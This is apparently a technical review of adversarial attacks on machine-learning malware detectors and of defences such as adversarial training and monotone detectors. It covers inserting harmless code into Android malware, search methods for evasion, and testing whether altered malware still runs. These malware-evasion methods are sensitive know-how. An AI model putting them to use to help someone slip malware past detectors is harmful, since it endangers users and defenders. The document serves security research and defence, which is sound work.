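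This is more than an attack needs, since one reachable vector that the model misclassifies is enough. It is the ideal case for the attacker, because searching over vectors is then as good as searching over real objects. Pierazzi and colleagues add that partial control is also useful. An attacker who can freely set only some of the features can search over those alone and still be sure that any result can be built. In the three-feature example, this means searching only over feature 1.

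Digital images come close to the ideal. An attacker can set any pixel to any of 256 levels without affecting its neighbours, and the result is still an image. The only error is a small one from rounding. A planned change of 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale is 7.65 levels, so the attacker must use 7 or 8, which is about 0.027 or 0.031. This is why work on images could treat the vector and the object as the same thing for so long.

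The condition no longer holds once the image must be a physical object. An attacker who prints spectacle frames can use only colours a printer can produce, and the pattern has to keep working when the wearer's head turns. Lighting and distance from the camera also alter the pixels, and Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attack on face recognition was not robust to certain changes in either.

### Searching with and without gradients

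Attackers who cannot set every feature freely need a way to search for usable changes. Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of search. In gradient-driven search, attackers use the model's gradient to choose what to change. In problem-driven search, they change real objects and use the model's responses to guide further changes.

Biggio and colleagues took the gradient-driven approach to PDF malware detectors. Their attack permits only additions, so no feature count may fall, and it limits the total distance from the original vector. Within those limits, it minimises

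g(x) − λ · (estimated density of harmless files at x)

where g is the malware score and λ sets the weight of the second term. This term is there because gradient descent can wander into regions where the training data had no files at all. A classifier's scores are unreliable there, so a low score may not mean much. The extra term pulls the search towards vectors that resemble real harmless files. It may also make the inverse problem easier, since real files produce vectors in those regions, but the attacker usually has to change more features.

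According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, adding fewer than 10 keywords was enough to evade a linear detector. In a harder test, the attacker knew the features but not the trained model, and had to compute gradients on a substitute trained on similar data. Most detectors failed after 30 to 40 additions. Biggio and colleagues got these results by changing feature values and did not build the corresponding PDF files.

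Gradient-driven search runs the model only a few times, but it requires knowledge of the features and an approximate way to turn feature vectors back into real objects. Xu and colleagues avoided both requirements with a problem-driven genetic search. They altered PDF files directly, kept those that the detector scored as less malicious, and altered them again. Every candidate was already a file, so they didn't have to convert a feature vector back into one. The search needed many queries to the detector, plus time to run the altered files and check that they still worked. An attacker with plenty of time may accept this, but a detector that limits or monitors queries would make the search harder.

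Quiring and colleagues used a different problem-driven method, Monte-Carlo tree search. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of source-code rewrites. The search tries sequences, checks how the classifier scores the resulting programs, and concentrates on the branches that did well. This lets it find sequences whose first step brings no benefit, which a greedy search would miss.

The method was tested on code by 204 programmers from a programming competition. The attack reduced the accuracy of two authorship classifiers from more than 88% to 1%. Imitating a particular programmer was harder but often possible. On average, the attack could alter the code of 77% to 81% of the other programmers in a group so that the classifier attributed it to a chosen member. The search needed only the classifier's scores, not its features or weights.

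An attacker who targets live network traffic has to choose changes before the whole record exists. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* reviews one attack that predicts how the current connection's features will develop and uses a program trained by trial and error to pick from a set of predefined packet changes. The attack evaded most of the tested classifiers at least 64.2% of the time.

Many attacks combine the two approaches. Some attacks on text use gradients to find the most influential words and then try real replacements. If the attacker cannot see the gradients, they can delete each word in turn and measure how much the model's score changes.

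### Adding harmless code to Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their framework with a mostly gradient-driven attack on Android malware. They inserted pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones to make them look more like harmless software to a detector. The attack only added code, leaving the malicious code in place, and its design ensured that the inserted code would never run.

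They attacked two linear detectors that used 10,000 of Drebin's features: a standard Drebin classifier and Sec-SVM, a hardened version by Demontis and colleagues that limits the size of each weight so that no single feature has much influence. Suppose a malicious app scores 0.9 above the threshold. If one harmless-looking feature has a weight of −1, adding it evades the detector. If weights are capped at 0.2 in size, the attacker has to add at least five features.

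The dataset contained 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. Pierazzi and colleagues trained the detectors on a random 66% of the apps and tested them on the rest. This split favours the detectors because the training and test apps come from the same period, whereas a detector in use has to classify newer apps. Before any attack, the standard detector caught 5,330 (90%) of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and the hardened one caught 4,108 (69%). Some of this difference came from how the researchers had trained the hardened detector.

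The attack targeted only the apps that each detector had caught, and it used full knowledge of that detector's features and weights. Before inserting a piece of code, it estimated which features the code would add. It discarded pieces that contained a feature typical of harmless apps but raised the malware score overall because of the other features that came with it.

One version of the attack stopped as soon as the app's score crossed the threshold, and the other continued until the score was well within the usual range for harmless apps. The table shows how often the insertion tool produced an altered app without an error, and how often the detector then classified that app as harmless.

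| Detector | Target score | Insertion without errors (%) | Evaded the detector, if built (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Just past the threshold | 89.5 | 100 |
| Standard | Typical of harmless apps | 85.0 | 100 |
| Hardened | Just past the threshold | 80.4 | 100 |
| Hardened | Typical of harmless apps | 73.3 | 100 |

Pierazzi and colleagues reported a 100% success rate, excluding the apps that their tool failed to produce. They attributed these failures to bugs in a research prototype rather than to any limit on the attack. Counting them as failed attacks lowers the success rate to between 73.3% and 89.5%. The failures were more common with the hardened detector, probably because each app needed more inserted code. Most insertions took less than 100 seconds, and none took more than about 33 minutes.

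To check that the altered apps still worked, the researchers installed and started them on an emulator. This test cannot show whether an app still does everything it did before, and later retests found serious faults. On the basic statistics the researchers compared, most altered apps stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of harmless apps.

Evading the hardened detector required adding more features, as its designers intended, but the altered apps were similar on those statistics to the ones that evaded the standard detector. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overestimates the protection hardening gives. A single piece of code can add many features, so an attacker who needs more features does not need proportionally more code.

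Scano and colleagues later measured how much the two counts differ. They fixed a bug in the original attack code and ran the attack on 100 malicious apps. By the attack's estimate, it changed an average of 5.0 features to evade the standard detector and 13.3 to evade the hardened one, so hardening appeared to multiply the number of changes by 2.7. The estimate excluded features that arrived with the code's dependencies. With those included, the averages were 20.7 and 26.6, a ratio of 1.3.

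## Testing whether altered programs still work

An attacker gains nothing by evading a malware detector with a program that no longer runs. This is rarely a problem for images, because researchers only have to check that the pixel noise is within a set limit. The size of a change doesn't show whether a program still works. Changing a single byte can stop it from starting, while adding a megabyte of data that it never reads may have no effect.

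No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect equivalence checker and wanted to know whether a program P stops. They could write a program A that prints "done", and a program B that silently runs P and then prints "done". A and B behave alike if P stops and differ if it doesn't, so the checker would solve the halting problem. *Tarallo* gives this limit as the reason for testing altered Windows malware instead of proving that it still works.

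Even attacks that use only changes designed to be harmless need testing, because the software that makes the changes may have bugs.

### From installing an app to comparing its behaviour

In the easiest test, researchers rebuild the altered app and install it. Passing shows that the file is intact, but the app hasn't run yet. In a stricter test, they start the app, use it for a while and look for crashes in the system log. This can still miss that an app has stopped stealing data, because malicious code often works in the background without showing anything on the screen or writing to the log.

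An even stricter test compares what the two apps do. Researchers record the original's calls to system functions, such as those that open a network connection or read stored data, and check that the altered app still makes them. Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and found that none had been tested this way. For two of them, researchers had checked only that the altered apps could be rebuilt.

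In their version of the test, Scano and colleagues ran each original app and its altered copy on a real phone, because some malware stays inactive when it detects an emulator. One program worked through the app's screens in a fixed order, and another recorded calls to security-related functions. Each pair of apps ran for four minutes. The altered app passed if it had no fatal errors, ran none of the inserted code, and called every monitored function that the original had called.

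If the original opens a connection, reads the contact list and sends a text message, a copy that does only the first two fails. A copy that does all three but texts the wrong number would probably pass, because the test compares which functions the apps call, not the results of those calls. The test also cannot detect damage to features that the original did not use in those four minutes.

Malware may behave differently from one run to the next, depending on the network, the timing and what else the computer is doing, so a call may be missing by chance. *Tarallo* therefore ran each program five times before the change and five times after it. It kept only the calls that the original made in every run, and required each of these to appear in at least one run of the altered version. If the original makes calls A, B and C in one run but only A and B in the others, the altered program has to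 make A and B.

Eighty-nine percent of the altered programs passed. The researchers treat this as a lower bound because some of the failures may be due to chance. But the rule can also be too lenient, since an altered program that made call A in one run and call B in another would pass even if it could no longer make both in the same run.

Running the altered programs also showed that the attack was less effective than it had seemed. When the researchers edited only the recorded sequences of calls, adding at most 20% more, 97.4% of the sequences evaded the detector. When they altered the programs themselves and ran them under the same limit, the better of two methods evaded the detector in 74.7% of runs. Some of the drop was probably because real programs were restricted to adding fewer kinds of call.

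### Retesting earlier attacks

Scano and colleagues applied their tests to three earlier attacks and to their own, DroidBreaker, which they published in June 2026. They ran the installation test on every altered app they had selected and the other two tests on at most 50 apps per attack. In the table, "insertion attack" means the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which adds code from harmless apps to malicious ones.

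| Attack | Rebuilt and installed | Ran without crashing | Made the original's calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Insertion attack, original code | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Insertion attack, one repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Insertion attack, two repairs | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |

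ADE, from the 2020 paper *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, adds small pieces to an app and disguises others. It failed to produce any apps from Scano's data, so the researchers tested 50 altered apps that ADE's developers had published. All 50 installed, but only 20 (40%) ran without crashing and only 8 (16%) also made all the original app's calls, so the attack's success rate depends on which test is used.

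The insertion attack fared worst with its original code. In the original experiment, at least 73% of insertions finished without errors. When Scano and colleagues ran the code years later, it built only 4 of 100 apps against the standard Drebin detector, none of which worked, and it built no apps against the hardened detector.

One repair let the code build all 100 apps, but every app in the sample failed when it started. The insertion tool had added malformed supporting code, which Android would not load. Once Scano and colleagues removed that code, all 50 sampled apps ran. In their table, 32 of the 50 also made the same calls as the originals, but in their text the number is 38. The functional rate, the share of altered apps that still behaved like the originals, was therefore either 64% or 76%.

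The retest shows that a sound design does not guarantee that an altered app will still work. Pierazzi and colleagues designed the attack so that the inserted code would never run, but Android checks code when loading it, so even unused code can stop an app from starting. The retest does not prove that the original results were wrong, because the attack depends on particular versions of several tools, and Scano and colleagues used a version of Android released after the original experiment.

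AdvDroidZero, a 2023 attack, also inserts code from harmless apps, but it needs only the detector's output. A third of the apps it altered failed the installation test. Scano and colleagues ran a sample of 50 altered apps, of which 8 crashed and another 14 ran but did not make every call the original app made.

### Correcting the success rate

Attack success rates often count every altered program that evades the detector, whether or not it still works. To correct for this, Scano and colleagues multiply two rates:

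rate of working evasive apps ≈ attack success rate × functional rate

AdvDroidZero evaded standard Drebin with 84% of apps when allowed up to 40 detector queries per app. The correction lowers this to 48% in the published table, although multiplying 84% by the stated functional rate of 56% gives 47%. On newer apps, the success rate falls from 31% to 18%. DroidBreaker's rates fall much less, from 94% to 86% on the older apps and from 96% to 88% on the newer ones.

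Multiplying the rates assumes that apps that evade the detector are as likely to work as apps that don't. If 84 of 100 apps evade it and 56 work, the number that do both could be from 40 to 56. It would be near 40 if the changes that best fool the detector are also the most likely to break an app.

The functional rates are also uncertain because each comes from only 50 apps. The 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to 69% for AdvDroidZero and 81% to 97% for DroidBreaker. The correction also doesn't account for the 34 AdvDroidZero apps that failed the installation test, so 48% may still be too high. Even so, the raw success rate greatly overstates the threat from an attack that breaks nearly half its apps.

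### Attack generators with uneven output

Some attacks seldom produce a program that evades detection, whether or not it still works. *Phantomware* (October 2026) tested 11 attacks on 285 samples of Windows malware, five from each of 57 families, against a detector that reads a program's raw bytes. Each attack kept searching after its first success, so it could produce several evasive versions of one sample.

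On average, each attack produced about 1.4 evasive versions per sample, but one attack made 56% of the total. It produced 2,443 evasive versions, or 8.6 per sample, and failed on only 3.5% of samples. The least productive attack made seven in total and failed on 99% of samples. Nine of the 11 attacks failed on more than half the samples.

An attacker who could try all 11 attacks would do much better, because all 11 failed on only 1.7% of samples. Longer searches might also have found more evasive versions, since each attack had only 15 or 80 rounds. But running all 11 took about 655 minutes per malware family, even without checking whether the altered files still worked. The experiment skipped this check because the files were used only as training data. The yields are therefore upper limits on the number of working programs.

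In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five attack generators, one of them in two configurations, on a much larger collection. They kept at most one altered version of each program, usually the one with the lowest malware score, and preferred files that had not grown too much. In the part of the dataset sorted by malware family, one generator supplied 47.5% of the 44,347 files and another 2.0%. These shares partly reflect the selection rule, so they do not directly measure how many evasive files each generator could make.

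The generator that supplied nearly half the files also sometimes returned the same file for different inputs, or returned the input unchanged. Košťál and Jureček found 332 cases of the first fault and 59 of the second while building this part of the dataset, and 2,143 and 443 in a second part, which was sorted by malware type. They rejected all these files and used other generators' output where they could. An unchanged file still works, but if the detector had already missed the original, the returned copy would count as a successful evasion even though the generator hadn't changed it.

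The detector originally caught 18,750 of the programs in the family part of the dataset, and 98.4% of these had an altered version that evaded it. Košťál and Jureček did not test whether the altered programs still worked, and they acknowledge that generators sometimes produce faulty files. The share of detected programs with a working evasive version would be about 90% at DroidBreaker's functional rate of 92%, and about 55% at AdvDroidZero's rate of 56%. Neither rate comes from Windows malware, so these figures only show how much the missing test could matter. Choosing the file with the lowest malware score may also favour broken files, since damage to a program can remove the features a detector looks for.

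### Evasive apps that still work

DroidBreaker shows that an attack can evade a detector while leaving most of the altered apps working. In both the white-box and the black-box tests, 46 of 50 apps kept the monitored behaviour of the originals, and none crashed. Two of the other four had protection against repackaging, and they also broke when the researchers took them apart and rebuilt them unchanged. For the remaining two, the recording tool could not capture all the calls, so those apps may have worked.

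The 92% functional rate comes from the attack's own developers, who excluded apps with packed code (code compressed or encrypted to hide it) and tested only apps built for certain versions of Android. The rate could be lower for malware that resists repackaging. Even so, defenders cannot rely on attacks breaking the malware they alter.

DroidBreaker's white-box attack also changed far less of each app than the insertion attack did. It altered an average of 8.6 components, such as permissions, function calls and web addresses, and made the file 0.17% larger. The insertion attack altered 913.5 components and made the file 23.9% larger.

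An app can still work after many changes. DroidBreaker's black-box attack altered about 330 components per app, nearly 40 times as many as the white-box version, and had the same functional rate. AdvDroidZero altered thousands. The kind of change probably matters as well as the number, since DroidBreaker adds or disguises individual components, while the other two attacks import whole blocks of code.

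Importing whole blocks also makes an attack's effect on the detector harder to predict. Against standard Drebin, the insertion attack changed about four times as many features as expected. Most of the extra features came from supporting code, some of which had also made the apps crash. Removing part of that code in the second repair may have reduced the number of extra features.

The evidence that attackers can predict side effects, contrary to Pierazzi's view, comes from testing small changes against two detectors that use Drebin's features. Against two detectors with other kinds of features, Scano and colleagues used only the black-box attack, which doesn't require predicting side effects. When unexpected side effects occur, their white-box method tries changes one at a time and keeps only those that help.

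## Does training on noise protect against realistic attacks?

Adversarial training needs many adversarial examples, and realistic ones are slow to generate. PGD can alter the feature vector of a Windows program in about 0.002 seconds. AIMED, an attack that changes the program itself and runs it to check that it still works, takes 45.3 seconds per example. At those rates, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED. If training on PGD examples also protected against the realistic attack, a defender would save nearly all of that time and would not have to design a realistic attack.

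### Cheap examples on text, traffic and malware

In 2022, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this idea in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. They trained one copy of each model on unrealistic examples, which take little compute to generate, and another on the same number of realistic ones. They then ran the realistic attack against both. The table shows the percentage of altered inputs that each model classified correctly. Neris, Rbot and Virut are botnets.

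| Data | Realistic attack | No adversarial training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News stories | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris traffic | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot traffic | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut traffic | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
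| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the attack that needed less computation misspelled influential words, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while TextFooler replaced them with similar words, such as "faintly". Training on misspellings improved robustness to TextFooler only 12% to 31% as much as training on TextFooler's own examples did. For PWWS, another synonym attack that neither model had trained on, the figure was 36% to 56%. Training on misspellings for 20 rounds instead of five didn't help further.

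The text results depend on treating TextFooler as a realistic attack. A proofreading tool filtered out only 7.3% of its successful attacks, compared with 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks, but Morris and colleagues had found that TextFooler often changes a text's meaning. The comparison is therefore evidence that training on one kind of change protects poorly against another, but weaker evidence that valid examples make better training data.

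Training a botnet detector on PGD's easily generated examples protected it as well as training on FENCE's realistic ones. None of PGD's records satisfied the rules that link traffic features, while all of FENCE's did, yet both kinds of training raised accuracy under FENCE attacks to 100%. The paper's text gives slightly different figures from its table, including an accuracy of 99.7%. PGD training also reduced ordinary performance less. On Virut traffic, the chance that the detector scored a random botnet record above a random harmless one fell from 80.0% to 78.8% after PGD training and to 71.9% after FENCE training.

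A detector that flagged every record would score 100% on altered botnet records, so a perfect score does not rule out a rise in false alarms. The ranking measure does not rule it out either, because it does not depend on the threshold at which the detector raises an alarm.

For malware, training on the easily computed examples made almost no difference, and using four times as many did not help. Training on AIMED's examples raised accuracy under attack by 19 percentage points and accuracy on unaltered programs from 90.6% to 91.2%. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradient for PGD to follow, so the researchers computed the PGD examples on a separate neural network, which may have made them less useful.

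The genetic search MoEvA2 did well on loan and botnet records but not on malware. Although all the malware records it generated satisfied the known rules, training on them slightly lowered accuracy under attack, to 75.8%. Generating each example also took 36 seconds, nearly as long as with AIMED.

### Comparing direction and distance

To explain these results, the researchers compared how the cheap and realistic attacks moved the same input. If a is the cheap attack's change and b is the realistic attack's change, their cosine similarity is

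(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This measure is 1 if the changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To compare distances across datasets, the researchers divided the length of each change by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class.

Suppose an unrealistic attack moves a malicious program by (1, 0), a realistic attack moves it by (3, 4), and the nearest harmless program is 4 away. The cosine similarity between the two moves is 3/5 = 0.6. The relative distance is 1/4 = 0.25 for the unrealistic attack and 5/4 = 1.25 for the realistic one.

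The researchers concluded that examples that take little compute to generate help when they shift inputs in a similar direction to realistic ones and about as far. The next table lists their measurements and the share of realistic training's benefit that training on these examples achieved. They took the text measurements inside the language model, and the malware figures are for PGD.

| Data | Similarity of direction | Distance, cheap attack | Distance, realistic attack | Share of benefit (%) |
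|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24 |
| Neris traffic | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100 |
| Rbot traffic | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100 |
| Virut traffic | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3 |

Malware fits the explanation, since the examples that took little compute to generate moved in a different direction from the realistic ones, covered far less distance and gave almost no protection. Text fits less well, because misspellings closely matched synonyms in direction and distance but gave less than a third of the benefit. On Neris and Virut traffic, PGD moved records only about a quarter as far as FENCE and still gave full protection.

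Other measurements may explain these exceptions. TextFooler's examples were more spread out inside the language model than the misspellings, so training on misspellings may have left some regions uncovered. On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE both changed the same feature most, a count of bytes sent. These explanations are plausible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and three kinds of data are too few to choose between them. The training methods also differed. The researchers generated new adversarial examples throughout the botnet models' training but retrained the malware detector on a fixed set.

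The malware distances also need careful interpretation because the paper prints a standard deviation of 629 beside MoEvA2's average distance of 0.02, a combination that is arithmetically impossible for so few files. If the standard deviation belongs to AIMED instead, a few extreme files may account for most of AIMED's average distance of 42.26.

### Mixed results on other malware detectors

A year earlier, *Realizable Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Malware* (Labaca-Castro, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison for universal perturbations, in which an attacker applies the same change to many inputs. Such changes appeal to criminals who disguise malware for paying customers, because one search produces a change they can reuse on many programs. Inserting one piece of harmless code let 98% of 4,503 malicious apps evade a linear Drebin detector.

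To defend a neural network that used Drebin's features, the researchers searched during training for the sequence of insertions that fooled the current model most often. They applied this sequence to malware in the training data and kept the malware label. For comparison, they trained other copies of the network on changes to the feature vector that did not have to correspond to a real app. After training, they ran a new search for universal changes against each model. The table shows the results for sequences of up to ten insertions, with detection measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

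| Training | Attack success (%) | Unaltered malware detected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adversarial training | 99.5 | 90.0 |
| Up to 40 feature changes, mixed with unaltered malware | 66.6 | 87.7 |
| Up to 40 feature changes, no unaltered malware | 3.6 | 34.7 |
| Insertions from real apps | 19.7 | 87.1 |

Training on feature changes alone gave the lowest attack success rate, but the detector then missed about two-thirds of ordinary malware. Among the models that remained useful, training on real insertions gave much better protection. The linear detector gained far less from the same training, and the attack still succeeded against it at least 82.6% of the time.

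Generating real adversarial examples throughout training would have been too slow for a Windows malware detector, so Labaca-Castro and colleagues measured how often the real attack changed each feature, then altered feature vectors at random with the same frequencies. They ignored links between features, so many of these vectors may not correspond to any program. At one threshold, the success rate of ten-step attacks still fell from 32.4% to nearly zero, while detection of unaltered malware fell from 92.1% to 83.6%. Examples that are quick to generate can therefore protect a malware detector if they imitate the changes a real attack makes, but measuring those changes requires running the attack first.

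Detectors that read a program's raw bytes are another exception to the 2022 malware result. CPS-VO's project report *Securing Safety-Critical Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) summarises experiments in which a generic gradient method for discrete data improved robustness. In most cases, training on a lower-effort version of an attack also gave some protection against the full version. The best result cut one attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. The full study, *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023), also found that training on some kinds of attack can protect against others.

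Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, studied this question again using more than 1,000 Android malware detection models. They tested two realistic attacks: Pierazzi and colleagues' white-box insertion attack and EvadeDroid, which needs no knowledge of how the detector works. The attacks that take less compute were PGD and JSMA, which uses gradients to choose individual features to change.

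Valid adversarial examples are not always better to train on. For a deep network with Drebin features, training on the insertion attack gave 63.6% robustness against that attack but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training on JSMA examples, which take less computation to generate, gave 59.3% robustness against the insertion attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

The outcome depended on the features and the type of model. Training a linear detector on EvadeDroid gave 31.7% robustness against the insertion attack with RAMDA's 379 features, but only 0.5% with Drebin's much larger set. A smaller feature set gives attackers fewer ways to evade the detector, so training on one attack is more likely to protect against another.

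Bostani and colleagues plotted how often training and attacks changed each feature. For the robust models they examined, training had changed many of the same features as the attacks. This supports the idea that the botnet training succeeded because PGD and FENCE relied on the same feature. Bostani and colleagues also found that deep networks often improved with more examples that took little compute to generate, whereas the 2022 study had found no benefit from extra ones.

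Training on JSMA and PGD examples, which are easier to generate, reduced accuracy on ordinary apps more than training on the insertion attack did, at least for simple models. The measure was F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The linear detector with Drebin features had an F1 of 86.1% without adversarial training, 85.1% after training on the insertion attack, 82.5% after JSMA and 72.6% after PGD. The deep network's F1 did not fall, staying between 88.9% and 89.7% in the same comparison.

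The researchers made realistic examples faster to produce by calculating in advance how each insertion would change the feature vector. They could then make an example in about one second without building an app, compared with more than 200 seconds for the full process. One pass through the training data with the insertion attack could still take about 15 hours. For raw-byte detectors, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* describes a faster method that uses no adversarial examples but was far less effective.

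### Training against an attacker that learns

Recent defences use reinforcement learning to generate valid examples. An attacking program tries permitted changes, receives a reward when the result evades the detector, and learns which changes to make. The defender retrains the detector on the evasive examples and repeats the process.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, under the name AutoRobust, to a component of a commercial antivirus product. The component reads a report of what a program did in an isolated test environment, including the files it opened and the system functions it used. The attacker could add entries to a report and replace most kinds of entry, but could not remove any. If it renamed something, it had to do so throughout the report.

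The researchers ran 15 rounds of attack and retraining, then trained a new attacker from scratch to test the result on held-out programs. An attacker allowed up to 1,000 changes per report evaded the original detector 73.8% of the time. Gradient-based adversarial training lowered this only to 72.2%, while AutoRobust lowered it to 0.0%. With up to 2,000 changes, the rates were 80.2% for the original detector, 71.8% after gradient-based training and 1.6% after AutoRobust. The original detector was 99.0% accurate on unaltered reports, and both retrained detectors were 99.1% accurate.

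This is the clearest case in which training on noise failed and training on valid changes worked, but the test was narrow. All the malware came from three families and ran without a network connection. The attacker in the final test was new, but it was permitted the same changes as the attacker used in training. The researchers edited the reports rather than the programs, and confirmed on only a handful of programs that real software could produce such edits. Training this way took about 45 hours, and they estimated that changing and running the programs would have taken seven years.

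Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also give a theorem that if the best possible attacker with a given set of changes succeeds with probability 1 − p, the detector resists that set with probability p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but finding the best possible attacker is difficult. A trained attacker that always fails may have learned poorly, so the 0.0% result is strong evidence of robustness but not a guarantee. A detector's architecture can provide a guarantee, as in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025).

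*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026) uses reinforcement learning to modify Android malware so that it evades detection. The attacker learns which pieces of code from harmless apps to add and when to submit the result to the detector. In black-box tests, it received only the detector's verdicts and could submit each app up to 20 times. It evaded detection with 78.8% of malicious apps, compared with 65.2% for the best earlier Android attack.

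For adversarial training, the researchers gave the attacker full access to the detector. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker and kept every distinct evasive example it found during training. They compared this with training on a greedy version of the insertion attack, which always adds the code that lowers the malware score most. The table gives average attack success rates over seven detectors with Drebin features.

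| Detectors trained on | Success of the greedy attack (%) | Success of the REPLICANT attack (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The greedy attack | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| The REPLICANT attack | 16.3 | 9.9 |

Even against the greedy attack, training on REPLICANT's examples protected detectors better than training on the greedy attack itself. The researchers attribute this to variety, because the greedy attack keeps reusing the same few pieces of code while REPLICANT tries many combinations as it learns. The experiment did not separate variety from the other differences between the two methods. The advantage varied between detectors. A linear detector trained on the greedy attack remained almost completely vulnerable to both attacks, while two of the neural networks resisted the greedy attack slightly better after training on it than after training on REPLICANT's examples.

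In the first month of testing, both kinds of adversarial training lowered the detectors' average F1, from 80.4% to 77.3% after training on the greedy attack and to 74.8% after training on REPLICANT's examples. Over three years, the order reversed, with averages of 26.7% without adversarial training, 27.8% with the greedy attack and 29.5% with REPLICANT. All three averages are low because apps and malware change, and a detector that is never updated gradually stops recognising new malware.

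*REPLICANT* does not compare its method with noise-style training, so its results concern only which valid examples to use. Those results rest on calculated feature vectors rather than rebuilt apps. The calculation assumes that malware still works after code is added, but Scano and colleagues found that it often did not when they retested earlier insertion attacks. A broken example may still be useful for training if its features resemble those of a working one.

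### New malware and new kinds of change

A detector in use needs regular updates to recognise new malware, and these updates can undo its adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues updated detectors each month with 400 correctly labelled apps that the detectors had been least sure about. The updates raised the three-year average F1 of the adversarially trained detectors from 29.5% to 47.9%, but also raised a white-box attacker's average success rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding a round of adversarial training to each update kept the attacker's success rate at 0.6%, with an F1 of 49.0%.

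The attacker in that test did not adapt to the updates, so 0.6% is probably too optimistic. In the earlier test, new attackers trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the fixed attacker here.

Protection also depended heavily on which changes the defender had included in training. The researchers repeated the adversarial training with only half of the pieces of code. When REPLICANT was limited to the same half, it succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained on its own examples and 49.5% against those trained on the greedy attack. The researchers then made the remaining pieces available to REPLICANT in stages, without retraining the detectors. With the full set, its success rate rose to 91.3% against detectors trained on its own examples and 96.1% against those trained on the greedy attack.

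## Detectors built to withstand a set of allowed changes

Adversarial training protects a detector mainly against changes like those it was trained on, and the protection can vanish when an attacker gains new material to insert. A defender can instead specify the kinds of change an attacker can make and build a detector whose verdict cannot be reversed by them. This guarantee holds however many changes of those kinds the attacker makes, whereas a guarantee based on a norm ball covers only changes up to a fixed size.

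Suppose a detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags any app that scores 0 or more. One malicious feature has a weight of +3, and each harmless feature has a weight of −0.5. An app with only the malicious feature scores 3, but adding seven harmless features lowers its score to −0.5, so the detector misses it even though the malicious feature is still there. Capping the size of the weights, as the hardened Drebin detector does, forces an attacker to add more features, but enough additions still work.

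If no weight can be negative, adding features to an app cannot lower its malware score, and the detector is called monotone. The harmless features now have a weight of 0, so the malicious app still scores 3 however many of them it gains. The threshold has to be above 0, because an app with no features scores 0.

A monotone detector cannot use harmless features as evidence that an app is safe. Suppose a harmless app has the +3 feature and ten harmless ones. The original detector gives it 3 − 5 = −2 and lets it through. A monotone detector with a threshold of 2 gives it 3 and flags it. Raising the threshold above 3 avoids this false alarm, but the detector then also misses the malicious app.

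### Non-negative networks

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested non-negative weights on two detectors trained on two million Windows files. MalConv is a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, and the other is a linear model that looks for particular six-byte sequences. The attacker had full knowledge of both but could only add content. Of 1,000 malicious files, 95.4% evaded the ordinary MalConv, and adding 41 sequences always evaded the ordinary linear model. With non-negative weights, the evasion rates fell to 0.6% for MalConv and 0% for the linear model.

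The remaining 0.6% came from the way MalConv reads files. It needs an input of fixed length, so it fills the space after a short file with padding. Malicious files in the training data were shorter on average, and the network had learned to treat padding as slight evidence of malware. Adding content to a file left less room for padding, so an attacker who only added content could still remove some of that evidence from the network's input. Fleshman and colleagues suggest training the network so that padding contributes nothing.

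Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 94.1% to 89.4% for MalConv and from 95.5% to 91.1% for the linear model. Most of the new errors were missed malware. MalConv missed 2.8% of malicious files without the constraint and 11.2% with it, and the share missed by the linear model rose from 1.3% to 11.5%. The drop in accuracy varied more for spam filters, which fell from 99.7% to 93.6% on one collection of emails and from 96.5% to 82.6% on the other. Adding four to seven well-chosen words got every spam message past the ordinary filters, but no added word could help against the constrained ones.

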